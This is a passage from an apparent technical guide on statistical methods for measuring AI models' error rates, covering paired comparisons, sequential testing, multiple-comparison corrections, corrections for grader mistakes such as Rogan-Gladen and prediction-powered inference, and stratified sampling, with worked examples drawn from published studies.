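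Fitting a mixed model can also go wrong without an obvious sign. In an early version of a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the software estimated the variance between groups as zero although the data were grouped, so the analysis ignored the grouping. Some of the fits by Długosz and colleagues failed to converge, so they refitted the model to 2,000 resamples of the original problems. Refitting changed which results were significant in several cases, including some where the first fit had produced no warning. For a single AI model's error rate, a clustered standard error is simpler and seems the better default. A mixed model is more useful when a tester has many AI models and wants to know where the variance comes from.

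### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, a tester can subtract one score from the other on each prompt and calculate the standard error of the average difference. The variance of that average is

V/n, where V = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B) + E[σ_A²]/K + E[σ_B²]/K.

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same prompts, which is common. Testing the models on separate prompts would remove this term and increase the variance.

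To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two models at the 5% level, a tester needs n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² prompts, where V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on each prompt. Miller's figure of 969 questions for a 3-point difference assumes no run-to-run variance, which is realistic only when the tester scores answers by their probabilities. It also uses a V of 1/9, although the correlation of 0.5 in the example gives 1/12, or about 730 questions. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, run-to-run variance adds 1/6 per model to the 1/12, and the tester needs about 3,600 questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions could reliably detect only differences of nearly 6 points or more.

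Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing models than for estimating a single error rate, because pairing results by prompt cancels the difficulty that the models share but leaves the run-to-run variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variance from prompts and from repeated runs for many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance was usually larger. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models with accuracy around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with many runs per problem. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for rare safety failures.

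For rare errors, the gain from pairing depends on how many failures the models share. The earlier comparison of a 2.4% error rate with a 1.2% rate took 1,900 separate prompts for each model. When both models run on the same prompts, the standard test, McNemar's, is based only on the prompts where exactly one model fails. The comparison then needs about 1,300 shared prompts if half of the new model's failures are also failures of the old one, and about 650 if all of them are.

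### Looking at the results before the planned end

Many drug trials last for years, so a committee looks at the results partway through in case the drug is clearly harmful or clearly works. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers test at the 5% level in each of five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. Trial designers therefore plan the looks in advance and set stricter thresholds. With five looks, the Pocock rule requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each one instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, so the final analysis is almost as powerful as in a trial without early looks.

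An AI tester can check the results after every answer. Suppose a developer applies Zhao's rule to the billing chatbot, but recalculates the ordinary upper bound after each conversation and stops as soon as it falls below 2.5%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2.5% would then pass within 680 conversations about 16% of the time, instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of conversations, the chatbot would certainly pass eventually.

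*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) recommends a *confidence sequence* for this situation. This is a series of intervals, one computed after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid. Statisticians call such methods *anytime-valid*.

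One way to build such a method is to treat the test as a bet against a claim. To test whether the chatbot's failure rate is 2.5% or more, the developer starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 0.988/0.975, or 1.013, after each conversation without a failure and by 0.012/0.025, or 0.48, after each failure. These factors compare how likely the outcome is under a failure rate of 1.2% and under one of 2.5%. If the true rate is 2.5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The chatbot passes if the score reaches 20. To get a confidence sequence, a tester runs a similar test on every possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose scores are below 20.

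A chatbot with no failures passes this test after 227 conversations, and each failure adds about 55. The fixed test needed only 119 conversations without a failure, so being able to stop at any time requires more conversations in that case. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.2% would pass after about 700 conversations on average, close to the 680 in the larger fixed test, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass after about 315. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to test claims about a language model's average loss, of which an error rate is one example.

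*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the tester stops once the interval is narrow enough. The test items must be in random order, because otherwise the model might answer all the easy questions first. According to the paper, Inspect, a widely used testing framework, doesn't shuffle items by default. Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule if the prior and the statistical model are right, but the 95% intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true error rate in 95% of tests. Rare errors are a particular problem because intervals are narrower when the estimate is low. With no errors in the first 100 cases, the Jeffreys interval is less than 2.5 percentage points wide and the test might stop, while a test of the same model with two early errors would continue. Tests that stop early would therefore tend to be those that found few errors by chance.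 An anytime-valid test seems safer for deciding whether a failure rate is below a limit.

### Testing many kinds of error

A developer who compares two equally good models on 20 independent kinds of error, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Drug companies deal with this by naming one or a few primary outcomes in advance and correcting for the number of tests. AI researchers often skip basic statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

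The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a threshold of 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, rather than the chance of any false positive.

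Correcting for multiple comparisons can reduce the number of significant differences between models on a leaderboard. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. All eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant at the 5% level before correction, but only five were after Holm correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers because only average scores were available. A paired analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps.

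Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a moderate increase in the number of prompts. For 20 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction requires about 90% more prompts for the same power. If a developer finds none of the 20 kinds of error in n prompts and wants all 20 upper bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound rises from 3/n to about 6/n.

Whether a correction for multiple testing is needed depends on the claim. "The new model is better on at least one kind of error" needs one, because every extra test is another chance to be wrong. No correction is needed for "All 20 error rates are below their limits", because if even one rate is too high, the model must pass that test by luck, which has at most a 5% chance when each test uses a 5% significance level. However, requiring a model to pass every test can reject good models. If each test passes a good model 80% of the time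 and the tests are independent, the model has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. To give it an 80% chance overall, each test needs a power of about 99%.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is among the AI studies that follow the clinical-trial pattern. It applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across its main tests, labels the rest exploratory, and reports their uncorrected p-values. A developer could treat error types the same way, and follow up an unexpected rise in an exploratory type by testing again on new prompts.

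## Errors made by the grader, and how automatic scores can save human labels

The intervals so far allow for chance in the choice of cases, but they assume that every label is correct. The *grader* is the person, program or language model that labels each output as an error or not. A grader makes the same kinds of mistake in every sample, so they don't average out.

### When most flags are false

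Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 100,000 answers, and the grader catches 90% of errors but wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers. The grader will flag 9 of the 10 errors and about 100 of the 99,990 good answers. The measured rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

As with cases selected by customer complaints, grading more answers only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The interval typically runs from 89 to 129 per 100,000 with 100,000 graded answers, and from 107 to 111 with 10 million. The measured rate is also nearly useless for tracking progress, because it would fall by only 4% if the developer halved the true error rate.

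In general, a grader with *sensitivity* r (the share of errors it catches) and false-flag rate f (the share of good answers it wrongly flags) gives a measured rate of

rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true error rate. When errors are rare, the false-flag rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, with a language model as the grader. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured rate, while a sensitivity of 90% lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false flags, and treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the items behind it.

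This problem is hard to see on a benchmark that contains many errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect bad citations. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags are bad. Ranking graders by the share of their flags that are correct gives the same order at any error rate, because the order depends only on the ratio of r to f. A benchmark can therefore identify the best grader without showing whether it is good enough.

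When errors are common, missed errors matter more and can make the measured rate too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a language model that catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. This model overstates the error rate if the true rate is below 25% and understates it if the true rate is higher. In their simulations, 95% intervals based on such labels almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates. A grader can also miss nearly every error. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the automatic judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

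### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

For the grader with 109 flags per 100,000 answers, this gives (109 − 100)/0.899, or 10 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues recommended the correction for language-model graders in 2025, and several evaluations have since used it. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, reports corrected rates for its open-ended tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviews of a scientific paper make similar points.

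A tester rarely knows r and f, and has to estimate them from a calibration set, which consists of cases that both people and the grader have labelled. If this set contains m₁ errors and m₀ good answers, and the grader has labelled n other cases with a measured rate of p, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

More automatic labels shrink only the first of the three terms in the square brackets.

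Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those errors but also flags 2% of correct answers. The measured error rate is then 6.4%, and after a million answers the usual 95% interval is 6.35% to 6.45%. If people label 1,000 answers at random, they will find about 50 errors. The corrected rate is then about 5%, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points, mostly because the false-flag rate is uncertain. The corrected interval, roughly 3.9% to 6.1%, is more than twenty times as wide as the uncorrected one, but it contains the true rate, which the uncorrected interval misses.

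For rare errors, the extra uncertainty can exceed the error rate itself. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the measured rate is 109 per 100,000. A tester who estimates the false-flag rate at 0.09% instead of 0.10% gets a corrected rate of 21 per 100,000, and one who estimates it at 0.11% gets a negative rate. To estimate the true rate to within 50%, people would have to label about 1.9 million good answers, compared with about 150,000 answers if they didn't use the automatic grader.

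### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator r − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. The standard error of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/J, so a J of 0.1 makes any chance error in the measured rate ten times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before relying on a corrected estimate, and cites earlier work by Greiner showing that the correction can increase the mean squared error.

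A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a clear warning that the correction is unreliable. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores for language-model judges were above 100%, and 28 of those had 95% intervals entirely above 100%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset were negative. For that dataset, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human labels.

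Replacing negative corrected rates with zero can hide real errors. The study of AI reviewers found 3 false flags in 94 calibration cases, a false-flag rate of 3.2%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was lower than that. But the Wilson interval for 3 in 94 runs from 1.1% to 9.0%, so the true error rate could be a couple of per cent when the corrected rate is zero. The study's bootstrap redraws both of the grader's error rates each time, though, so its intervals include this uncertainty. When a grader flags nothing, as in *Catching One in Five*, the correction formula gives zero or less, however many errors people have found.

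Fiedler shows that using the same estimates of r and f for two models can reverse the result of comparing them. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In this case study, a shared correction gave a confident estimate in favour of the wrong model.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. This threshold is sensible, but the estimates of r and f still have to be good. Dobi and colleagues take them from random subsamples of the same probability sample that gives the main estimate, because the grader may err more often on widely seen or risky content than on cases that happen to be at hand.

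### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't estimate r and f separately. The grader labels all N cases, and people label n of them chosen at random. On those n cases, the tester calculates the average gap between the human and automatic labels, then adds it to the automatic average:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ).

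Here ŷ is the grader's label and y is the human label, each 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all the cases, and the second covers only those that people labelled.

Suppose the grader flags 6.4% of a million answers, and people label 1,000 of them. Among those 1,000, the grader flagged 70 and people found 54 errors. The average gap between the human labels and the grader's is −1.6 percentage points, so the estimated error rate for the million answers is 4.8%.

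When N is much larger than n, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √n. If 21 of the 70 flags were false and the grader missed 5 errors, the 95% interval is 3.8% to 5.8%. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 5.4% and an interval of 4.0% to 6.8%. The automatic labels help because they show that the grader flagged more of the 1,000 answers than usual (7.0% instead of 6.4%), so this sample probably contained more errors than usual too.

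Survey statisticians have used this formula, which they call the *difference estimator*, since the 1970s. When they have a prediction for everyone in a population, perhaps from census records, and the true value for a random sample, they add the sample's average prediction error to the population's average prediction. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two formulas are identical. Angelopoulos and colleagues had acknowledged this in their original paper, which also extends the method to medians and regression coefficients.

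The same estimate can be written as the human average plus a correction for an unrepresentative draw:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(automatic average over all cases − automatic average over the labelled cases), with λ = 1.

A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. Mozer shows that PPI++ matches another survey method, the generalised regression estimator. With a poor grader, λ shrinks towards 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 5.0% and an interval of 4.1% to 5.9%.

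The method doesn't require the grader to be accurate. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain that a random sample of human labels supports valid conclusions even when the AI labels are arbitrarily biased. They consider agreement between several language models much weaker evidence, because models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes. But the method's usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, so it has the same weakness as the Wald interval when errors are rare. If people and the grader happen to agree on all 1,000 labelled answers, the interval will have almost no width.

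### How many labels a grader saves

The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) let us compare the methods. The last three columns of the table give the value of each human label when automatic labels are unlimited. A value of 2 means that 1,000 human labels with the grader give the same precision as 2,000 without it.

| True error rate | Errors caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned (PPI++) |
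|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 0.5% | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Where the value is below 1, the tester is better off ignoring the grader. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for right-or-wrong labels PPI++ matches the most efficient estimator they derive. PPI++ seems the best default when people label a random subset.

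Lee and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the calibration set contains a different share of errors from the cases being tested, provided that r and f are the same in both. Suppose the tester reuses an old calibration set in which half the answers are errors. With the grader in the second row, the average gap in that set is +4 points, so prediction-powered inference would give 10.4%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the correct 5%.

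Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the cases for human labelling are chosen at random, no unbiased estimator can use automatic labels to reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic labels. This factor is at most 2 if the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades, and at most 2/ε if it makes a fraction ε as many. To cut human labelling by 90%, a tester therefore needs a grader that makes no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

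This is why a high agreement rate is a poor guide to savings. The grader in the last row of the table matches the human labels on 99.9% of answers but saves only about 7% of the labels. A program that never flags anything would match the human labels on 99.99% of the same answers and save none.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, right-or-wrong labels from strong models cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when the model under test was the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, none gave a lower variance than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The limit on savings depends on how a grader's mistakes compare with those of the model it grades, and both keep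 improving.

Automatic scores can also guide the choice of cases for people to label, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proposes. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that once testers sample evenly across ten bands of scores, a further correction cuts the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

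### When raters or outputs differ from deployment

Prediction-powered inference fails if people label a biased selection of cases. Kawano and colleagues point out that the average gap between human labels and automatic scores in such a selection is also biased, so the method can't correct for the oversampling of rejected responses in their PRISM simulation.

The raters can also be the wrong people. A company might want to know how often the users of a health chatbot, many of them older, would find its answers unsafe, but collect ratings from younger crowdworkers. Some crowdworkers may also skip upsetting conversations. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a method for this situation. A language model rates each output while imitating a person with stated characteristics, such as a given age and education. The tester uses these synthetic ratings,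 together with the characteristics of the rater and the output, to train a second model, μ̂, that predicts human ratings. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average of μ̂ over the deployment cases) + (average of α̂ × (y − μ̂) over the human-rated cases).

The weight α̂ is larger for combinations of rater and output that are more common in deployment than in the test. Suppose people over 40 make up 70% of users but only 20% of raters. Each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If they complete only half of the ratings they start, the weight doubles to 7 and the unfinished ratings count as zero. The formula becomes prediction-powered inference when every weight is 1 and the grader's own label replaces μ̂.

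Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because it works if either μ̂ or the weights are correct. If μ̂ predicts human ratings correctly, the remaining gaps average zero with any weights. If the weights are correct, the weighted gaps measure μ̂'s error in deployment, and adding them removes it. To avoid testing μ̂ on the ratings it learned from, Guerdan and colleagues split the data into parts and test it on each part after training it on the others.

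They tested the method on one fully synthetic dataset and two built from real ratings, controlling how biased the selection was. Its intervals still contained the true value at levels of bias where those of existing methods no longer did. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the method handles unplanned bias in a real deployment. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike in the test and in deployment. Neither part of the method can correct for a difference that nobody recorded, like the patients' frailty in the carotid surgery trial.

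### Blinded committees and unchecked negatives

In many drug trials, an independent committee decides whether each reported event, such as a suspected heart attack, meets the trial's definition. The members don't know which treatment the patient received, so their hopes for the drug can't influence the decision. They still make mistakes, but should make them equally often in both groups. If the true rates are 4% and 2%, a committee with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-flag rate of 2% would measure 5.5% and 3.8%. The measured difference is smaller than the true one, but it still favours the treatment with the lower true rate.

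AI testers should likewise hide which model produced each answer. Blinding may not be enough when the grader is a language model, because language models tend to favour their own outputs, and Fiedler's example shows how differently a judge can perform on two models' answers. Blinding is less useful for estimating a single error rate, because there is no second group with the same mistakes to cancel them out, but it still helps to hide the automatic verdict from the people who check it. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges biases human labels towards that verdict.

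Having several people label each case also helps, since human labellers sometimes flag good answers too. Pinterest validates its grader against the majority vote of three people. If three people each caught 90% of errors, wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would estimate a true error rate of 10 per 100,000 almost exactly. In practice, people tend to get the same borderline cases wrong, so the improvement would be smaller.

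Doctors may biopsy only patients whose scan looks suspicious, so nobody finds out how many cancers the scan missed. This causes *verification bias*, which makes the scan's sensitivity look too high. AI testers create the same bias when people review mainly the flagged answers. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers are errors, and the grader catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. People check all 6,400 flagged answers and a random 1% of the rest. They find 4,500 errors among the flagged answers and about 5 among the others, so the grader seems to have caught 99.9% of errors and wrongly flagged 67% of good answers. Counting each checked answer from the unflagged group 100 times brings both figures back to about their true values.

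*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, includes a safeguard against verification bias. Clinicians reviewed conversations that automatic systems had flagged for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also reviewed a random sample of 600 from all traffic, without knowing which the systems had flagged. The study uses the rule of three to bound the rate of missed failures, which gives 0.5% for 600 conversations. This would still allow up to 100 missed failures in 20,000 conversations.

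## Stratified sampling and error rates for subgroups

An automatic grader can replace only some human labels, but a tester can learn more from the rest by choosing carefully which cases to label. In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the traffic into subgroups called strata, such as task types or risk levels, and draws a separate random sample from each. This can make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise, and it lets the tester decide how many cases to sample from each subgroup.

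### How to divide 2,000 cases

Suppose that 95% of a developer's traffic is ordinary, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 5% is risky, with an error rate of 4%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or 0.295%. The developer can tell which conversations are risky but doesn't know the error rates, and can grade at most 2,000 conversations.

As when reweighting an existing test set, the developer estimates the overall rate by weighting each stratum's observed error rate by its share of traffic. The variance is again

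Σ pₖ² eₖ(1 − eₖ)/nₖ.

Each stratum's share of traffic pₖ and error rate eₖ are fixed, but the developer can now choose nₖ, the number of its cases to grade. Under *proportional allocation*, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the traffic. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician who described it in 1934, gives the smallest variance for a fixed total of n cases:

nₖ = n × pₖsₖ / Σ pⱼsⱼ, where sₖ = √(eₖ(1 − eₖ)).

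Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in stratum k. It is 0.032 for ordinary traffic and 0.196 for risky traffic, so the developer should sample risky conversations at 6.2 times the rate of ordinary ones. The table compares this with other ways to divide the cases:

| | Ordinary cases | Risky cases | Expected errors | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 1,900 | about 100 | 6 | 0.121 |
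| Proportional | 1,900 | 100 | 6 | 0.120 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 41 | 0.100 |
| Neyman | 1,508 | 492 | 21 | 0.089 |
| Mostly risky | 200 | 1,800 | 72 | 0.214 |

Proportional allocation barely helps because it removes only the variance from differences between the strata's error rates, which is 2.5% of the total here. The share is small because most conversations contain no errors, even among the risky ones. Neyman allocation does much better, and a simple random sample would need about 3,700 cases to match it. The allocation in the last row finds the most errors but has the largest standard error, because 200 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely for 95% of the traffic.

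The developer must weight the results because the Neyman sample will contain about 21 errors in 2,000 cases, or 1.06%, which is over three times the true rate.

The allocation formula uses the error rates that the developer is trying to estimate, but a rough guess is often enough. If the developer guesses 0.01% for ordinary traffic instead of 0.1%, the formula divides the cases almost equally, and the standard error is still only 0.100 points.

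A small pilot can mislead the developer more than a rough guess would. A pilot of 100 ordinary conversations has a 90% chance of finding no errors. If it finds none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no further cases to ordinary traffic. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split. Adding half an error to each count guards against this problem. Zero errors in 100 then becomes a rate of about 0.5%, ordinary traffic gets about 1,740 of the 2,000 cases, and the standard error is 0.094 points. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the allocation after every label. It draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution, then samples the stratum where one more label would reduce the overall variance most. Strata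 with uncertain variances therefore keep getting some labels.

Confidence intervals need care even with the best allocation. The 1,508 ordinary conversations have a 22% chance of containing no errors. The usual formula would then treat the ordinary error rate as exactly zero, and a typical 95% interval for the overall rate would run from 0.11% to 0.29%, just missing the true rate.

### Unequal chances of selection

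A tester can go further and give every case its own chance of selection. If case i has chance πᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* of the error rate among N cases is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sampled cases. An error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors, because on average 99 similar ones went unsampled. The estimator is unbiased for any probability sample.

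Stratified sampling is a special case. If the developer's log holds a million conversations, each error in the Neyman sample counts as 630 errors if it comes from an ordinary conversation and about 102 if it comes from a risky one. The expected total is 2,950 errors, an error rate of 0.295%.

The estimator can be very imprecise when errors occur in cases with a tiny chance of selection. If a conversation whose risk score gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection is sampled and turns out to be a failure, it adds 10,000 errors to the estimated error count. A common remedy, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights 1/πᵢ instead of by N. This introduces a small bias but usually reduces the variance when the weights differ greatly.

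### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has sampled daily for over a year, with unequal chances of selection, to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Dobi and colleagues explain that user reports are a poor substitute for sampling because people don't report harmful content they were looking for. The estimated rate correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

An item j with Cⱼ views that day gets a risk score sⱼ from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Its chance of selection on each draw is proportional to

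Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the sampling frame. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the risk score plays no part in the label.

To estimate the rate, Pinterest weights each sampled item by its views divided by its chance of selection. The views cancel, so the weight is proportional to 1/(sⱼ + ε). An item with a score of 0.9 therefore counts about a ninetieth as much as one with a score of 0.01. Pinterest calculates the 95% interval from the spread of the weighted results. It also resamples the day's items to check whether a few heavily weighted ones dominate the estimate.

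In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. The gain in precision is probably smaller. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, the score raised the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Without the score, the same narrowing would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

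Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. Squaring the score narrowed the simulated interval by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, nearly all the sampled items had high scores, and the occasional low-scoring violation had an enormous weight.

A bad score makes the estimate less precise but not biased. In a simulation, making the score much worse at separating violations from other content widened the interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate. Pinterest can therefore replace its risk model and still compare new estimates with earlier ones. The company checks this by calculating the estimate with both the old and the new scores.

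The same sample also provides rates by country, age of the content and the part of the site where people saw it. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a difference between two weeks equal to 5% to 6.5% of the average rate, if daily errors are independent. But in many policy areas, labelling problems and changes in topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, and a larger sample would not reduce the variation they cause.

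An AI developer could copy most of this design. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer, so a risk score for each conversation would be enough, without the number of views. The developer would still need to correct the labels for the grader's mistakes.

### What strata save in practice

Proportional allocation can save far more labels than in the opening example if the strata separate successes from failures well. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an image classifier. They sorted images into ten strata by how likely the classifier was to be right, as predicted by its own confidence or that of a stronger model. Compared with simple random sampling, this cut the estimate's mean squared error about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but not at all on a third,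 where the predictions barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

Proportional allocation was never worse than simple random sampling in these tests, as theory predicts for large strata. Neyman allocation was sometimes worse, because it had to use predicted rather than true variances. On one dataset, it assigned too few labels to images on which the classifier was confident but often wrong.

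Later studies of language models had the same problem. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 sampling methods on 17 models that classify code. The models look for copied functions, security vulnerabilities and signs that programmers have put off necessary maintenance. For each method and each of seven features that can guide sampling, such as the model's confidence, they estimated accuracy from 200 labels and repeated the test 30 times. The table gives the median error in percentage points, with the range across features:

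| | Copied code | Postponed maintenance | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Widely spaced strata (KCenterHT) | 1.9–2.3 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.8–3.3 |
| Randomly spaced strata (D²Strat) | 2.0–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 1.9–5.7 | 2.2–7.4 | 2.9–5.9 |
| Unequal chances (RHC sampling) | 8.5–11.3 | 6.1–13.2 | 12.5–16.7 |

KCenterHT spaces the centres of its strata as far apart as possible on the feature's scale, then samples at random within each stratum. It beat simple random sampling on every task with every feature. On the maintenance task, simple random sampling would have needed between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many labels to match it. KCenterHT found about as many failures as simple random sampling on the first two tasks, so the gain probably came from the strata, not from sampling more of the risky cases.

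Neyman allocation did badly when it relied on the model's confidence or similar measures, with errors of 4.1 to 5.9 points. The errors fell to 1.9 to 2.9 points when it used a feature that compares an input with the training examples. RHC sampling, which favours risky cases, found 71 to 97 failures in 200 copied-code cases, compared with 41 for simple random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were far worse. A method that helps with debugging can therefore give poor estimates of the error rate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this for a small language model that judges whether reviews are positive. Its stratified method found at least 70 failures in 200 cases, compared with about 16 to 23 for simple random sampling, but often estimated accuracy less well.

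Liu and colleagues measured the gain from forming strata separately from the gain from dividing labels unequally among them. They used datasets in which people had already labelled every answer, so the true averages were known. In all eight tests on human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without strata than with ten strata based on an automatic judge's score and proportional allocation. For one system that answers questions and cites evidence, the error was almost three times as high without the strata.

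Unequal allocation was much less reliable. For 19 such question-answering systems, the researchers used the scores to predict the variance in each stratum and allocated labels accordingly. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and rose for six, by up to 71.7%.

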